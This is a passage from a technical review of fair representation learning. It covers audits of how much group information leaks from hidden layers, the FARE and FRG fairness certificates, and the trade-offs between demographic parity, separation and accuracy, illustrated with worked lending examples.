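Raising γ consistently made BinaryBernoulli fairer but less accurate, with most of the change between 0.01 and 0.5. In the Variational Fair Autoencoder, γ is the weight on the maximum mean discrepancy, and it had little effect on either measure. That model's decisions were already mostly fair but inaccurate, so it had less room to become fairer. The best adversarially trained models were about as good as BinaryBernoulli's, but they appeared at arbitrary values of γ. Cerrato and colleagues suspect this is because two networks that train against each other are hard to balance.

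This is the clearest practical advantage in the paper, and it does not depend on the lemma. A penalty with a direct formula is easier to control than a second network, even if it measures only part of the information. But the correlations come from a single dataset, and they describe how predictably γ changes GPA, not how much information about ethnicity remains in the layer.

### Digits on coloured backgrounds

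The last experiment used Biased-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with colour as the sensitive attribute. As in the digit experiment of Ragonesi and colleagues, each digit has its own colour in training and a random colour in the test images. Here the digit's own colour appears in 99% or 99.5% of the training images. The table shows the percentage of test digits that each method recognised. The figures for all but the two binary methods come from an earlier study by Bahng and colleagues. ReBias, LearnedMixin and RUBi are methods for training on biased data.

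| Method | Colour matches digit in 99% of training images | In 99.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 89.1 | 72.1 |
| ReBias | 88.1 | 76.0 |
| LearnedMixin | 88.3 | 78.2 |
| RUBi | 93.6 | 90.4 |
| BinaryMI | 88.54 | 89.08 |
| BinaryBernoulli | 96.02 | 90.64 |

BinaryBernoulli had the highest accuracy at both levels, although its lead over RUBi at the higher level was only 0.24 points. BinaryMI was much better than the plain network at the higher level and slightly worse at the lower one. Cerrato and colleagues chose their networks' settings by automated search and took the plain network's results from the other study, so differences in design may account for some of the improvement.

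The high accuracy also rules out group-invariance on the training images, where colour and digit are almost the same variable. If the other 1% of images have one of the nine remaining colours at random, H(Y|S) is 0.11 bits. Since I(T;Y) ≤ I(T;S) + H(Y|S), an invariant layer, for which I(T;S) = 0, could carry at most 0.11 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify a digit. An accuracy of 96% requires at least 2.95 bits. So if the network recognised the training digits as accurately as the test digits, its layer had at least 2.8 bits of mutual information with the background colour during training.

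## 2023 to 2025: testing and certifying hidden layers

If a random forest fails to predict the sensitive attribute from a layer, another kind of model may still succeed. For their ten-year review, Cerrato and colleagues therefore used automated machine learning, software that tries many models, settings and ways of preparing the data, and keeps the combination that predicts best.

### An audit of eight methods

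The audit covered six datasets, four of which (Adult, German, COMPAS and Bank marketing) were already standard in the field. The other two contain US census data on income from Alaska and Hawaii, with race as the sensitive attribute. Cerrato and colleagues chose these states because automated search predicted race from the original features much better than linear models did, which suggested that information about race would be hard to remove.

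For each method and dataset, they split the data 15 times into a training part and a test part. On each training part they tried 100 settings with threefold cross-validation and kept the one that best predicted the true outcome Y. They then retrained the network at 11 values of γ between 0 and 1, minimising

(1−γ) × (loss for predicting Y) + γ × (fairness loss).

This took about 225,000 model fits. The software then searched for the best predictor of S from the second-to-last layer of each retrained network, which took another 110,000 fits. Cerrato and colleagues scored that predictor on the test set.

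The methods made about equally good decisions on most datasets, but their hidden layers differed much more. Raising γ made the decisions fairer.

| Method | How it removes information about S | Layer values | Prediction of S at high γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BinaryMI | Penalty on joint information | Random zeros and ones | Near chance |
| DetBinaryMI | Same penalty | Coarsely rounded, not random | Near chance |
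| Variational Fair Autoencoder | Maximum mean discrepancy | Random draws | Near chance |
| Moyer and colleagues | Compression and a decoder that receives S | Random draws | Near chance |
| Deep Domain Confusion | Maximum mean discrepancy | Continuous, not random | Often well above chance |
| DebiasClassifier | Adversary | Continuous, not random | Often well above chance |
| Prototypes (Zemel and colleagues) | Equal average assignments | Continuous, not random | Often well above chance |
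| NVP | Collects information about S in one number and sets it to zero | Continuous, not random | Often well above chance |

Some of the prototype method's leakage came from its implementation, not its objective. Cerrato and colleagues used the version in the AIF360 library, which always returns the same continuous vector for a given input instead of drawing a prototype at random. As the two-prototype example showed, this vector can reveal everyone's group even when a drawn prototype carries no information about group.

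### Fair decisions from a leaking layer

On COMPAS, the adversarially trained network made mostly fair decisions at high γ, but its hidden layer still contained information about ethnicity. A producer who checked only the decisions would have thought the layer was safe to release.

Cerrato and colleagues suggest that decisions based on a hidden layer may look fair because the final classifier is weak. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B repay their loans. A classifier that always predicts repayment correctly approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, a gap of 20 percentage points. One that is right 75% of the time, for repayers and defaulters alike, approves 55% and 45%, a gap of 10 points. At 50% accuracy the gap disappears. The layer may be the same in all three cases, and a bank that trains a better classifier on it would widen the gap again.

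This explanation fits COMPAS less well, because the adversarially trained network had the best combination of accuracy and fairness there. A final classifier can also be accurate while giving no weight to the part of the layer that reveals the group, but another user's classifier might use that part.

### What a search for leaks can establish

If a predictor can identify people's group from the hidden layer better than chance on new people, this shows that the layer is not group-invariant. The predictor's accuracy also gives a minimum for the worst harm a user of the layer could do. If its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies in the two groups) is 65%, a user who approves everyone it assigns to one group creates a gap of 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.3, or 30 percentage points, between the groups' approval rates.

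Failing to find a leak proves much less than finding one. Suppose a layer has 20 binary neurons that behave like independent fair coins, and S records whether an odd number of them fire. S is independent of any 19 of the neurons but is determined by all 20. A model trained on a few thousand people would have seen almost none of the more than one million possible patterns and would probably do no better than chance, but a user who knew the rule could identify everyone's group. The low scores of the random and rounded layers are therefore good evidence against leaks that standard models can find, but they are not evidence of zero mutual information.

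The low scores could come from the layer's randomness or from its coarse values, and DetBinaryMI helps to separate the two. It keeps BinaryMI's penalty but replaces the random draws with a rounded sigmoid. Scores on its layers also approached chance, so randomness is not necessary and coarse values can be enough. The Variational Fair Autoencoder and Deep Domain Confusion both penalise the maximum mean discrepancy, but only the first draws its layer at random. Comparing them suggests that randomness helps, although the two networks also differ in other ways.

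The audit also included γ = 0, where the layer is binary but has no penalty. Prediction of S approached chance only at higher values of γ, so the binary layer alone does not explain the result. But raising γ also lowers the weight on predicting Y, and at γ = 1 a layer that outputs the same values for everyone is optimal, so some of the decline may come from the layer losing information in general, not just about S.

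Cerrato and colleagues interpreted the results as confirming their theorem that one-to-one networks keep all information about S. The results are consistent with the theorem, but a ReLU version of the adversarial network, to which the theorem does not apply, also did not consistently remove the information. Poor training could explain both failures. The researchers chose each network's settings for accuracy at γ = 0, which may have put adversarial methods at a disadvantage because they are hard to balance.

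### FARE: a layer with a limited number of values

To give a regulator an upper limit on the gap, the producer needs to bound the accuracy of every possible predictor of S, including those nobody has tried. By McNamara and colleagues' bound, the largest gap any user can create is 2b* − 1, where b* is the highest balanced accuracy achievable when predicting S from T. For a continuous layer, b* depends on probability densities that are generally unknown.

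Gitiaux and Rangwala had studied how well a sample can approximate these densities. In *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (2020), they proved that the average error in estimating the worst gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the sample size, if the χ² mutual information between features and layer is finite. χ² mutual information is a variant of mutual information that gives more weight to large differences in probability. It is infinite for a deterministic layer that preserves continuous features exactly, so the theorem gives no bound in that case, and they added noise to make it finite. Because the theorem bounds only the average error over all possible samples, it doesn't guarantee a small error for the one sample a producer has.

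*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) provides a certificate that holds with a stated probability for the producer's own dataset, without assumptions about the data's distribution or the user's classifier. It does this by restricting the encoder to sorting people into k cells and giving everyone in a cell the same representation. The producer can then count how many members of each group fall into each cell.

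Their encoder is a decision tree, which splits people repeatedly by one feature at a time. The final branches are the cells. Each split minimises

(1−γ) × 2p_Y(1−p_Y) + γ × [0.5 − 2p_S(1−p_S)],

averaged over the two resulting branches. Here p_Y is the share of people in a branch with a positive outcome, and p_S is the share who belong to one of the two groups. The first term favours branches with similar outcomes, and the second favours branches with equal numbers from both groups. In one tree with six cells, for example, one cell contained people over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science.

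### A certificate for three cells

Suppose there are two equally large groups and the encoder has three cells.

| Cell | Share of group A | Share of group B | Group A's share of the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 55.6% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| 3 | 20% | 30% | 40% |

A user can create a gap of at most 10 points, by approving everyone in cell 1 and nobody in cell 3. Decisions in cell 2 don't affect the gap. Equivalently, the best guess of a person's group is A in cell 1 and B in cell 3, which gives a balanced accuracy of 55%.

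The producer can only estimate these shares from samples. FARE uses three separate samples, and in this example each has 10,000 people and happens to match the table exactly. The certificate has at most a 5% chance of failing in total, and Jovanović and colleagues divide this into 0.5%, 4% and 0.5% for the three steps.

1. The training sample contains 5,000 people from each group, so each group's true share of the population is at least 48.6%, allowing for chance. Balanced accuracy weights a group by 1/(2 × its share), which is therefore at most 1.029.
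2. In the validation sample, cell 1 has 4,500 people, of whom 55.6% belong to group A. The true share is at most 57.4%. The corresponding limits are 52.3% for either group in cell 2 and 62.4% for group B in cell 3. Multiplying by 1.029 gives limits of t₁ = 0.591, t₂ = 0.538 and t₃ = 0.643.
3. In the test sample, the cells contain 45%, 30% and 25% of the people, so the average limit is 0.588. The true frequencies of the cells may differ slightly, and Hoeffding's inequality adds

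(0.643 − 0.538) × √( ln(1/0.005) / (2 × 10,000) ) ≈ 0.002.

The best balanced accuracy is therefore at most about 0.589, so the certificate is 2 × 0.589 − 1, or about 18 points. The true worst gap is 10 points. With a million people in each sample, the certificate would fall to 10.8 points.

More cells let the encoder preserve more detail, but each cell contains fewer people and needs a larger allowance for chance. The proof requires only independent samples of T and S, so it would also cover a binary layer if the producer released one random draw per person. But ten neurons have 1,024 possible patterns, so 10,000 people would average about ten per pattern, far too few for a useful certificate.

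### FARE on real data

Jovanović and colleagues measured the effect of the number of cells at three settings. The fairest setting put almost all the weight on mixing the groups and required at least 1,000 people per cell, while the most accurate setting required at least ten. Gaps and certificates are in percentage points.

| Setting | Maximum number of cells | Accuracy | Measured gap | Certificate |
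|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 3 | 73.5% | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| Fair | 50 | 77.7% | 0.4 | 8.2 |
| Balanced | 3 | 78.6% | 2.9 | 6.7 |
| Balanced | 50 | 80.5% | 4.9 | 19.1 |
| Accurate | 3 | 78.6% | 8.1 | 13.8 |
| Accurate | 50 | 81.2% | 5.8 | 30.3 |

In the accurate setting, increasing the number of cells from three to 50 lowered the measured gap but more than doubled the certificate. The certificate covers the worst classifier and includes the allowance for chance, while the measured gap comes from one classifier that was not trained to discriminate as much as possible.

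A test on Heritage Health, with people under and over 60 as the groups, shows that other classifiers can have larger gaps than the one a producer measures. A small neural network had an accuracy of 79.3% and a gap of 26.2 points, and the certificate was 39.1. The researchers then trained 24 more classifiers on the same cells, half to predict the outcome and half to be as unfair as possible. Some of these, including some trained only for accuracy, had larger gaps than the first network, but every gap was below the certificate.

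The restriction reduced accuracy only slightly on the main tasks, where FARE's most accurate version was at most 1.5 points below a classifier trained on the original features. Its tree took three seconds to train on California census data, compared with 19 to 57 minutes for the neural methods. FARE did less well at predicting five medical conditions not used in training. Other methods were often more accurate when the permitted gap was 20 points, and FARE's certificates for that limit ranged from 48 to 73 points, the highest of which is valid but of little use to a regulator.

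### FRG: accept an encoder or return nothing

FARE produces an encoder and then computes a guarantee for it. A producer who has to meet a legal limit would rather start from that limit, and *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (NeurIPS 2025) introduces a method for doing so, called FRG. The user chooses the largest acceptable gap ε and a failure probability δ. FRG should then either return an encoder whose worst gap exceeds ε with probability at most δ, or report "No Solution Found".

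The procedure divides the training data into two parts, 90% for finding an encoder and 10% for testing it.

1. On the larger part, FRG trains a variational autoencoder together with an adversary and keeps the adversary's estimated gap below ε. It doubles the allowance for chance at this stage, because repeated use of the same data makes an encoder look fairer than it is.
2. It then freezes the encoder and trains an adversary to predict S from the layer, still on the larger part.
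3. On the smaller part, it calculates a confidence interval for the difference between the two groups' rates of positive predictions by this adversary. If both ends of the interval are within ε of zero, FRG returns the encoder.

If the encoder fails, FRG does not try another one on the same test data, because with enough attempts an unfair encoder would eventually pass by luck.

The smaller part of Adult has about 2,500 people, a third of them women, enough for about 800 pairs of one woman and one man. Suppose the adversary's prediction is positive for 51.5% of one gender and 48.5% of the other. With δ = 0.1, the interval runs from −1.1 to 7.1 points. The encoder passes if ε is 8 points and fails if ε is 4.

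FRG uses a prediction of S to measure a gap in decisions because the two are directly related. Let Ŷ be any yes-or-no prediction from the layer, with rates r₁ and r₀ in the two groups, and let p be the share of people with S = 1. Then

Cov(Ŷ,S) = p r₁ − p [p r₁ + (1−p) r₀] = p(1−p)(r₁ − r₀).

Since Var(S) = p(1−p), the gap is

|r₁ − r₀| = |Cov(Ŷ,S)| / Var(S).

The adversary with the highest covariance with S therefore produces the largest gap. For the single neuron that fires for 60% of one group and 40% of the other, the covariance is 0.05 and the variance of S is 0.25, so the gap is 0.05/0.25 = 0.2.

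### The missing guarantee about the adversary

The confidence interval accounts for chance in measuring one adversary's gap, but not for the difference between that adversary and the best one. FRG's guarantee assumes that the adversary is optimal. Its developers list this among the method's limitations, along with the assumptions that people are independent samples from one population and that the test sample is large enough for a t-test. As in adversarial training, an adversary's result is a lower bound on what a user could achieve. FRG at least trains its adversary on a finished encoder, which can no longer adapt to it, but a layer like the one with 20 coins would still pass.

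To maximise the covariance, an adversary must predict S = 1 whenever the probability of S = 1 exceeds the population share p. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, it maximises ordinary accuracy instead. In the earlier example with a 5% minority, this adversary would miss the 27-point gap completely.

### How often the limits failed

The developers tested FRG on three datasets, with δ fixed at 0.1.

| Dataset | People | Sensitive attribute | Tasks besides predicting S | Limits on the gap |
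|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 41,000 | Gender | Income | 4 to 16 points |
| Heritage Health | 55,000 | Gender | Illness score, age over 50 | 4 to 16 points |
| California census | 195,000 | Marital status (five groups) | Income | 16 to 48 points |

They compared it with FARE, the methods of Song et al., Moyer et al. and Gupta et al., the method from *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, and CFAIR, which balances error rates across groups. They trained each method on 20 randomly drawn training sets and counted how often the gap on separate test data exceeded the limit.

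FRG exceeded the limit in at most 10% of runs and returned an encoder in at least 90%. FARE also stayed within the limits, but its predictions were usually less accurate and its certificates were often several times larger than ε. The other methods failed more than 10% of the time in at least some cases, even though the developers had chosen their settings to meet the limit on validation data. Failures were more common at stricter limits and when the user tried to predict S itself. Even Moyer's method, the most reliable of these, failed more often when the task was to predict S.

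Twenty runs are too few to confirm a failure rate of 10%. Even a method that never failed in 20 runs could have a true failure rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence.

FRG can also meet a strict limit by returning a useless layer. On Adult, with ε at 3.5 points and δ at 0.01, it found no solution when the allowance for chance in the search was at most 1.5 times the normal one. At twice the normal allowance, it always found a solution, and the AUC for predicting income was 0.59. At 2.25 times or more, it always returned an encoder, but the AUC was 0.50, the same as guessing.

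### Why FRG stopped using mutual information

The original version of FRG, presented in *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (Luo, Hoag and Thomas, 2023), used the theorem of Gupta and colleagues to convert ε into a limit on I(T;S). Its test required an upper bound on I(T;S) to stay below this limit with high confidence. The test used Song's C₁ as the bound and had no adversary. C₁ holds whatever networks are used, so the guarantee did not depend on an optimal adversary.

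On Adult, a permitted gap of 20 points translated into a limit of 0.0044 nats (0.0063 bits). The encoder met the limit and the gap stayed close to zero, but income predictions were poor. Luo and colleagues concluded that the constraint was far too conservative, and the 2025 paper keeps the experiment as an appendix to explain the change of method.

Most of the damage comes from C₁, which limits all the layer's information about a person, not only about S. Nobody could use 0.0063 bits in total to predict an evenly split outcome with more than 55% accuracy, even one unrelated to gender.

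The conversion from gaps to information is also stricter than necessary, because the proof by Gupta and colleagues overstates the possible gap by a factor of two. Correcting this raises the limit for a 20-point gap from 0.0044 to about 0.018 nats (0.026 bits). The higher limit is just as certain, but the experiment would still have failed because C₁ would have limited the whole layer to 0.026 bits.

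The same appendix illustrates the theorem's looseness with a layer from the experiments of Gupta and colleagues on Adult. The layer had about 0.035 nats of information and a measured gap of 15 points, while the theorem requires at most 0.0025 nats to guarantee a gap no larger than that. The appendix concludes that 0.035 nats would have been enough. That was true for one classifier on one layer, but another layer with 0.035 nats could allow a gap of about 28 points. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 15 points requires a limit of about 0.01 nats, so roughly a factor of four of the fourteenfold difference is avoidable, and the rest is needed to cover the worst case.

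Luo and colleagues tried to make the method usable by adding estimates of both sources of looseness to the limit. For a gap of 8 points on Adult, this raised the limit from about 0.0007 to 0.32 nats. The relaxed version predicted income well, and the gap exceeded 8 points in at most 10% of runs. It did similarly well on UTK-Face, a set of photographs with ethnicity as the sensitive attribute. But the estimates might be wrong, and the researchers acknowledged that the relaxed version no longer had a formal guarantee.

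FARE does not need to convert mutual information into a bound on the gap. The three cells in the example carry 0.011 bits about the group. Even if known exactly, this number implies only that the gap is at most 12.5 points, or 25 points with the published formula. The table of cells shows directly that the gap is 10 points. Whenever a layer has few enough values to estimate its mutual information reliably from counts, the same counts give the worst gap directly.

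## 2019 to 2026: conflicts with accuracy and equal error rates

Equal approval rates can go together with unequal error rates, as in the earlier hiring examples. A small lending population shows how this conflict depends on base rates and what it costs in accuracy. Half the applicants belong to group 0 (S = 0) and half to group 1 (S = 1). In each group, half have a steady job (U = 1) and half do not (U = 0), so S and U are independent fair bits. An applicant repays with probability

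P(Y=1) = 0.2 + 0.3S + 0.4U.

The layer outputs T = U, so I(T;S) = 0. A lender approves everyone with a steady job.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share approved | 50% | 50% |
| Share who repay (base rate) | 40% | 70% |
| True-positive rate | 75% | 64% |
| False-positive rate | 33% | 17% |
| Share of wrong decisions | 30% | 30% |

Of 100 people in group 0, 40 repay, and 30 of those 40 have a steady job. In group 1, 70 repay and 45 of them have a steady job. The lender therefore refuses creditworthy applicants more often in group 1 and approves future defaulters more often in group 0.

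The layer also loses information about repayment. S and U together carry 0.202 bits about Y, and T carries 0.120. The loss does not increase the number of wrong decisions here, because even a lender who knew S would be wrong at least 30% of the time. But it matters to a lender who sets interest rates, because people with a steady job repay 60% of the time in group 0 and 90% in group 1, compared with 75% overall.

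### A minimum number of errors

Demographic parity forces errors when outcomes are easier to predict. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if a decision satisfies demographic parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

The proof takes two steps. Let r be the common approval rate, and let p₀ and p₁ be the base rates. If a lender approves a share r of a group in which a share p₀ repays, at least |r − p₀| of the decisions in that group must be wrong. The same holds in the other group, so

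error₀ + error₁ ≥ |r − p₀| + |r − p₁| ≥ |p₀ − p₁|.

In the lending population, the errors add up to 0.6, and the bound is 0.3. The other 0.3 arises because repayment is hard to predict from a single feature. A lender that could predict repayment perfectly could reach the bound by approving the 40% of group 0 who repay and 40% of group 1, choosing only people who repay. It would make no mistakes in group 0 but would wrongly refuse 30% of group 1.

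At least one group must have an error rate of half the bound or more. Overall accuracy can still be high if that group is small. If group 1 made up 5% of the population in the example with perfect prediction, only 1.5% of all decisions would be wrong.

By the same argument, allowing a demographic parity gap of Δ lowers the bound to |p₀ − p₁| − Δ. A layer with 0.01 bits of information about membership in two equally large groups allows a gap of up to 0.118, so with these base rates the two groups' error rates must still add up to at least 0.18. In the 2022 journal version of their paper, Zhao and Gordon compare the result to an uncertainty principle.

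They also found that invariance helps when the best decision rules for the two groups are similar. A group-invariant layer then leads to similar overall error rates, a condition called accuracy parity. The lending population is an example, with 30% of decisions wrong in each group. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) recommends accuracy parity as an alternative to demographic parity because accuracy parity does not rule out a perfect predictor. But accuracy parity is weak on its own because the kinds of errors can still differ between groups. The lender's errors are mostly bad loans in group 0 and mostly wrongful refusals in group 1.

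### When nothing useful has to go

The conflict depends on which features the encoder receives. Zhou, Ip and Huang (2025), in *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning*, seek a layer that is independent of S and keeps all the information the features contain about Y. They argue that no layer can do both when Y depends on S. In the lending population, this is true for an encoder that receives both S and U. An encoder that receives only U can copy U, which meets both conditions even though repayment depends on the group.

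Zhou and colleagues also state a theorem that both conditions can hold whenever Y and S are independent, but the theorem needs a further assumption. Suppose the features give everyone in group A a 50% chance of repaying, half of group B a 10% chance, and the other half of group B a 90% chance. Both base rates are 50%, so repayment is independent of group. Yet a layer that keeps all the information about repayment must distinguish these three chances, which reveal everyone's group.

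*On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning* (Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti, 2022) derives a formula, not just bounds, for the best encoder at each point of the trade-off. These encoders are weighted sums of similarity scores between a person and the people in the training data. The paper replaces mutual information with a simpler measure of dependence, which detects every kind of dependence if the layer is approximately normally distributed. Otherwise it detects only differences between the groups' average activations, so a score of zero guarantees no more than *LEACE*'s linear erasure.

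### No layer for every population and task

The division of roles between a data producer and later users depends on one layer serving many purposes. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) calls trying to guarantee fairness with such a layer "basically a futile effort".

Their first result is that a rule based on the layer satisfies demographic parity in every population only if it gives every applicant the same decision. If a rule approves some possible applicants and refuses others, there must be a possible applicant in one group whom it approves and one in the other group whom it refuses. In a population where everyone in the first group resembles the approved applicant and everyone in the second resembles the refused one, the groups' approval rates differ by 100 percentage points.

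This covers extreme populations that no lender will meet. If a layer starts out invariant, the gap is limited by how much the population changes. For example, if the share of people with any given set of layer values changes by at most 3 percentage points within each group, the gap is at most 6 percentage points.

Lechner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a training set of 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a bank branch with 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. This example does not support their point, because changing only the group sizes leaves an invariant layer invariant.

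Their second result concerns separation, the requirement that groups have equal true-positive and false-positive rates. Even in a fixed population, no layer can allow accurate predictions of two different outcomes and also guarantee separation for both, unless the groups have equal base rates for each outcome. Suppose a layer reveals who will repay a loan, with base rates of 40% and 70% in the two groups, and also reveals a second outcome decided by a coin toss in both groups. A user asked to predict the second outcome could instead approve everyone who would repay. The true-positive rate for the second outcome would then be 40% in one group and 70% in the other.

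The guarantee fails here because it has to cover users who deliberately discriminate. Lechner and colleagues distinguish these users from those who only want accurate predictions. If a user predicts the second outcome perfectly, separation holds automatically, since the true-positive rate is 100% and the false-positive rate is 0% in both groups. A producer therefore has more freedom if it trusts its users to seek only accuracy.

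### Independence and separation together

A producer might want a layer that satisfies both I(T;S) = 0 and I(T;S|Y) = 0, so that every decision based on it has equal approval and error rates across groups. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) proved in *The Pokémon Theorem* that if base rates differ, such a layer carries no information about Y. *Fair Representation* (2021) had already concluded that a representation can satisfy several group fairness conditions exactly only if base rates are equal, and otherwise only approximately.

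The proof resembles that of He and colleagues for linear predictors, but with whole distributions of T in place of averages. Each group's distribution is again a mixture over the two outcomes, weighted by the base rate, so subtracting group 0 from group 1 gives

δ = p₁ δ₊ + (1 − p₁) δ₋ + (p₁ − p₀) ω.

Here δ is the difference between the groups' distributions of T. δ₊ is the same difference among people with positive outcomes, and δ₋ among people with negative ones. The predictive signal ω is the difference within group 0 between the distributions of T for positive and negative outcomes. Independence makes δ zero, and separation makes δ₊ and δ₋ zero. The remaining term, (p₁ − p₀) ω, must then be zero, so ω is zero if the base rates differ.

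For the lender who approves everyone with U = 1, the identity for the approval rates reads

0 = 0.7 × (−0.107) + 0.3 × (−0.167) + 0.3 × 0.417.

The signal contributes 0.125, and the unequal error rates cancel it. Equal approval rates are therefore possible here only because the error rates differ.

The abstract of *The Pokémon Theorem* states that "features that scrub out sensitive group information also scrub out all predictive signal", which sounds broader than the theorem itself. The theorem requires separation as well as independence, and independence alone can leave a predictive signal. For example, the representation T = U contains no information about the group but carries 0.120 bits about repayment.

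The title refers to another theorem in the paper. If the data can take infinitely many values, satisfying a finite list of fairness criteria does not prove that two groups have the same distribution, because some further criterion may always reveal a difference. Louizos's penalty has this weakness because it uses only 500 averages. The condition I(T;S) = 0 avoids the problem by requiring the whole distributions to be equal, though nobody can confirm that from a finite number of averages.

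### How much signal a little unfairness buys

Let ε be the size of δ, and let ρ be the larger of the sizes of δ₊ and δ₋. Rearranging the identity gives a limit on the signal in either group:

signal ≤ (ε + ρ) / |p₁ − p₀|.

For a yes-or-no decision, ε is the demographic parity gap, ρ is the larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates, and the signal is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. For a whole layer, all three are distances closely related to the maximum mean discrepancy.

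For the lender, ε is 0 and ρ is 0.167, so the limit is 0.56. The actual signals are 0.42 in group 0 and 0.48 in group 1. The limit loosens as the base rates get closer and disappears when they are equal.

A decision with equal error rates lies on the limit. From there, the producer can reduce ε by replacing the decision with a constant for a randomly chosen share of people. This shrinks the approval gap and the signal in the same proportion and keeps the error rates equal. The frontier is therefore a straight line up to the largest signal possible with equal error rates. Beyond that point, its shape depends on the data.

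Matsui Smola and Smola computed the frontier for income in Adult, reoffending in COMPAS, and income in California data from the American Community Survey (ACS). Their decision rules use a score and a separate, partly random cut-off for each group. The last column of the table shows the approval gap that a rule with equal error rates must have, which is the base-rate gap multiplied by the signal.

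| Dataset | Groups | Base-rate gap | Largest signal with equal error rates | Approval gap it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Men and women | 0.199 | 0.633 | 0.126 |
| COMPAS | Black and white defendants | 0.132 | 0.306 | 0.040 |
| ACS | White and non-white people | 0.086 | 0.636 | 0.055 |

In all 30 combinations of dataset and random split, this signal equalled the best that any cut-off could achieve in the group that was harder to predict. Equalising error rates therefore reduced the signal only in the group that was easier to predict.

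For the signal they achieved on new data, the rules produced 1.09 times the minimum unfairness on Adult, 1.87 times on COMPAS and 1.005 times on ACS. The COMPAS figure is uninformative because the test could not detect a factor below about 2.4.

The researchers also trained three kinds of encoder: an adversarial one, a variational one with a maximum mean discrepancy penalty, and one based on Zemel's prototypes. A logistic regression classifier on each layer always stayed below the limit. They point out that the limit follows from algebra and holds for any set of people, so this result is not evidence for the theorem. Most of the points were well below the line, so these classifiers were less fair than their signal allowed. The encoders may not be the only cause, since a weak final classifier also lowers the signal.

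### Requiring independence within each outcome

When base rates differ, the producer has to choose between the two conditions. The alternative to I(T;S) = 0 is

I(T;S|Y) = 0,

the condition for separation. The data-processing inequality also holds within each outcome, so every decision based only on T then has equal true-positive and false-positive rates. Unlike I(T;S) = 0, this condition allows a perfect predictor, because a layer that outputs Y satisfies it.

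The table compares four layers for the lending population, with information in bits. The third layer outputs a yes-or-no decision. In group 0, it outputs yes for 94% of people with a steady job, and in group 1, for everyone with a steady job and 18% of the others. In both groups, its true-positive rate is 71% and its false-positive rate is 31%.

| Layer | I(T;S) | I(T;S given Y) | I(T;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
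| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T = U | 0 | 0.016 | 0.120 |
| Decision with equal error rates | 0.010 | 0 | 0.113 |
| S and U | 1 | 0.933 | 0.202 |

Equalizing error rates reduces accuracy only slightly here. The third layer is wrong for 30.6% of group 0 and 30% of group 1. But it approves 47% of group 0 and 59% of group 1. Its encoder also requires each applicant's group as an input, which lenders may not be allowed to use.

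The chain rule connects the columns:

I(T;Y) + I(T;S|Y) = I(T;S) + I(T;Y|S).

For an invariant layer T, I(T;S) is zero, so the violation of separation is I(T;Y|S) − I(T;Y). This difference is how much more information T gives about the outcome Y when the group S is known than when it is not. For T = U, it is 0.136 − 0.120 = 0.016 bits.

The main drawback of this criterion is that the producer needs to know Y. A layer that satisfies it for loan repayment may violate it for another outcome, so the criterion lacks the general guarantee that made fair representation learning attractive to organisations that share data.

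### What separation costs

In December 2025, *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness With Equalized Odds Constraint* treated the design of such a layer as an optimisation problem. The goal is to maximise I(T;Y) with I(T;S|Y) = 0, a limit on I(T;X), and for every value t of the layer

Σ (p(s|t) − p(s))² / p(s) ≤ ε²,

where the sum runs over the groups. This last condition keeps the group shares among people with the same layer value close to those in the whole population. When ε is small, the paper approximates mutual information by squared distances, so that the best layer follows from the singular values of a matrix. In its numerical example, where every variable has two values, the layer can hold about 5.1ε² nats about the outcome. Halving ε therefore leaves a quarter of the useful information.

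That loss comes from the limit on group shares, not from separation. The paper assumes that the features depend on S only through Y. Any layer computed from such features satisfies I(T;S|Y) = 0, so the constraint in the title excludes nothing. The assumption fails in the lending population because 75% of repayers in group 0 have a steady job, compared with 64% in group 1.

Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, studied how much useful information, I(D;Y), a decision D can carry about the outcome Y at each level of separation violation, I(D;S|Y). If the decision-maker may choose between two rules by a coin toss and reveal the result, the frontier is concave. As the violation falls to zero, each equal reduction then loses at least as much useful information as the one before. On the Bank marketing data, the loss rose steeply near zero, and allowing a very small violation recovered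 nearly all the useful information.

Xu also showed that the conflict is unavoidable when the features are independent of S given Y and no outcome is exclusive to one group. Under these conditions, a rule that uses S can satisfy separation exactly, with equal error rates across groups, only if it carries no more information about Y than the best rule that ignores S.

Xu's training method penalises a plug-in estimate of I(D;S|Y), calculated from the average predicted probabilities for each combination of group and outcome. With two groups, two outcomes and a yes-or-no decision, the average error of an estimate from n people is about 1/n nats, or 0.0014 bits for 1,000 people. The error is this small because the method, like the prejudice remover, penalises one model's predictions rather than a whole layer. For the same reason, it guarantees nothing about other decisions.

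### Same data, new data

Whether the lost accuracy matters depends on where the model will be used. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, summarise an argument from *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) that removing group information cannot improve performance when test data have the same distribution as the training data. They define two goals:

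- A fair layer is effective if it has no information about S in the training data, while an ordinary network's layer would have some.
- It is harmless if, in the test data, it has as much information about Y as the full input does.

They prove that no layer can be both when the two distributions are identical. Their proof uses a lemma that a group-invariant layer can depend only on features caused by the disease, not on features caused by group membership. The lemma is false unless one rules out exact cancellations. For example, whether two independent fair coin flips match depends on both flips but is independent of each.

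A shorter argument avoids the lemma. A harmless layer T determines the probability of Y given the input. An ideal ordinary network stores only that probability, so its layer is a function of T. By the data-processing inequality, if T has no information about S, then the ordinary layer already had none to remove.

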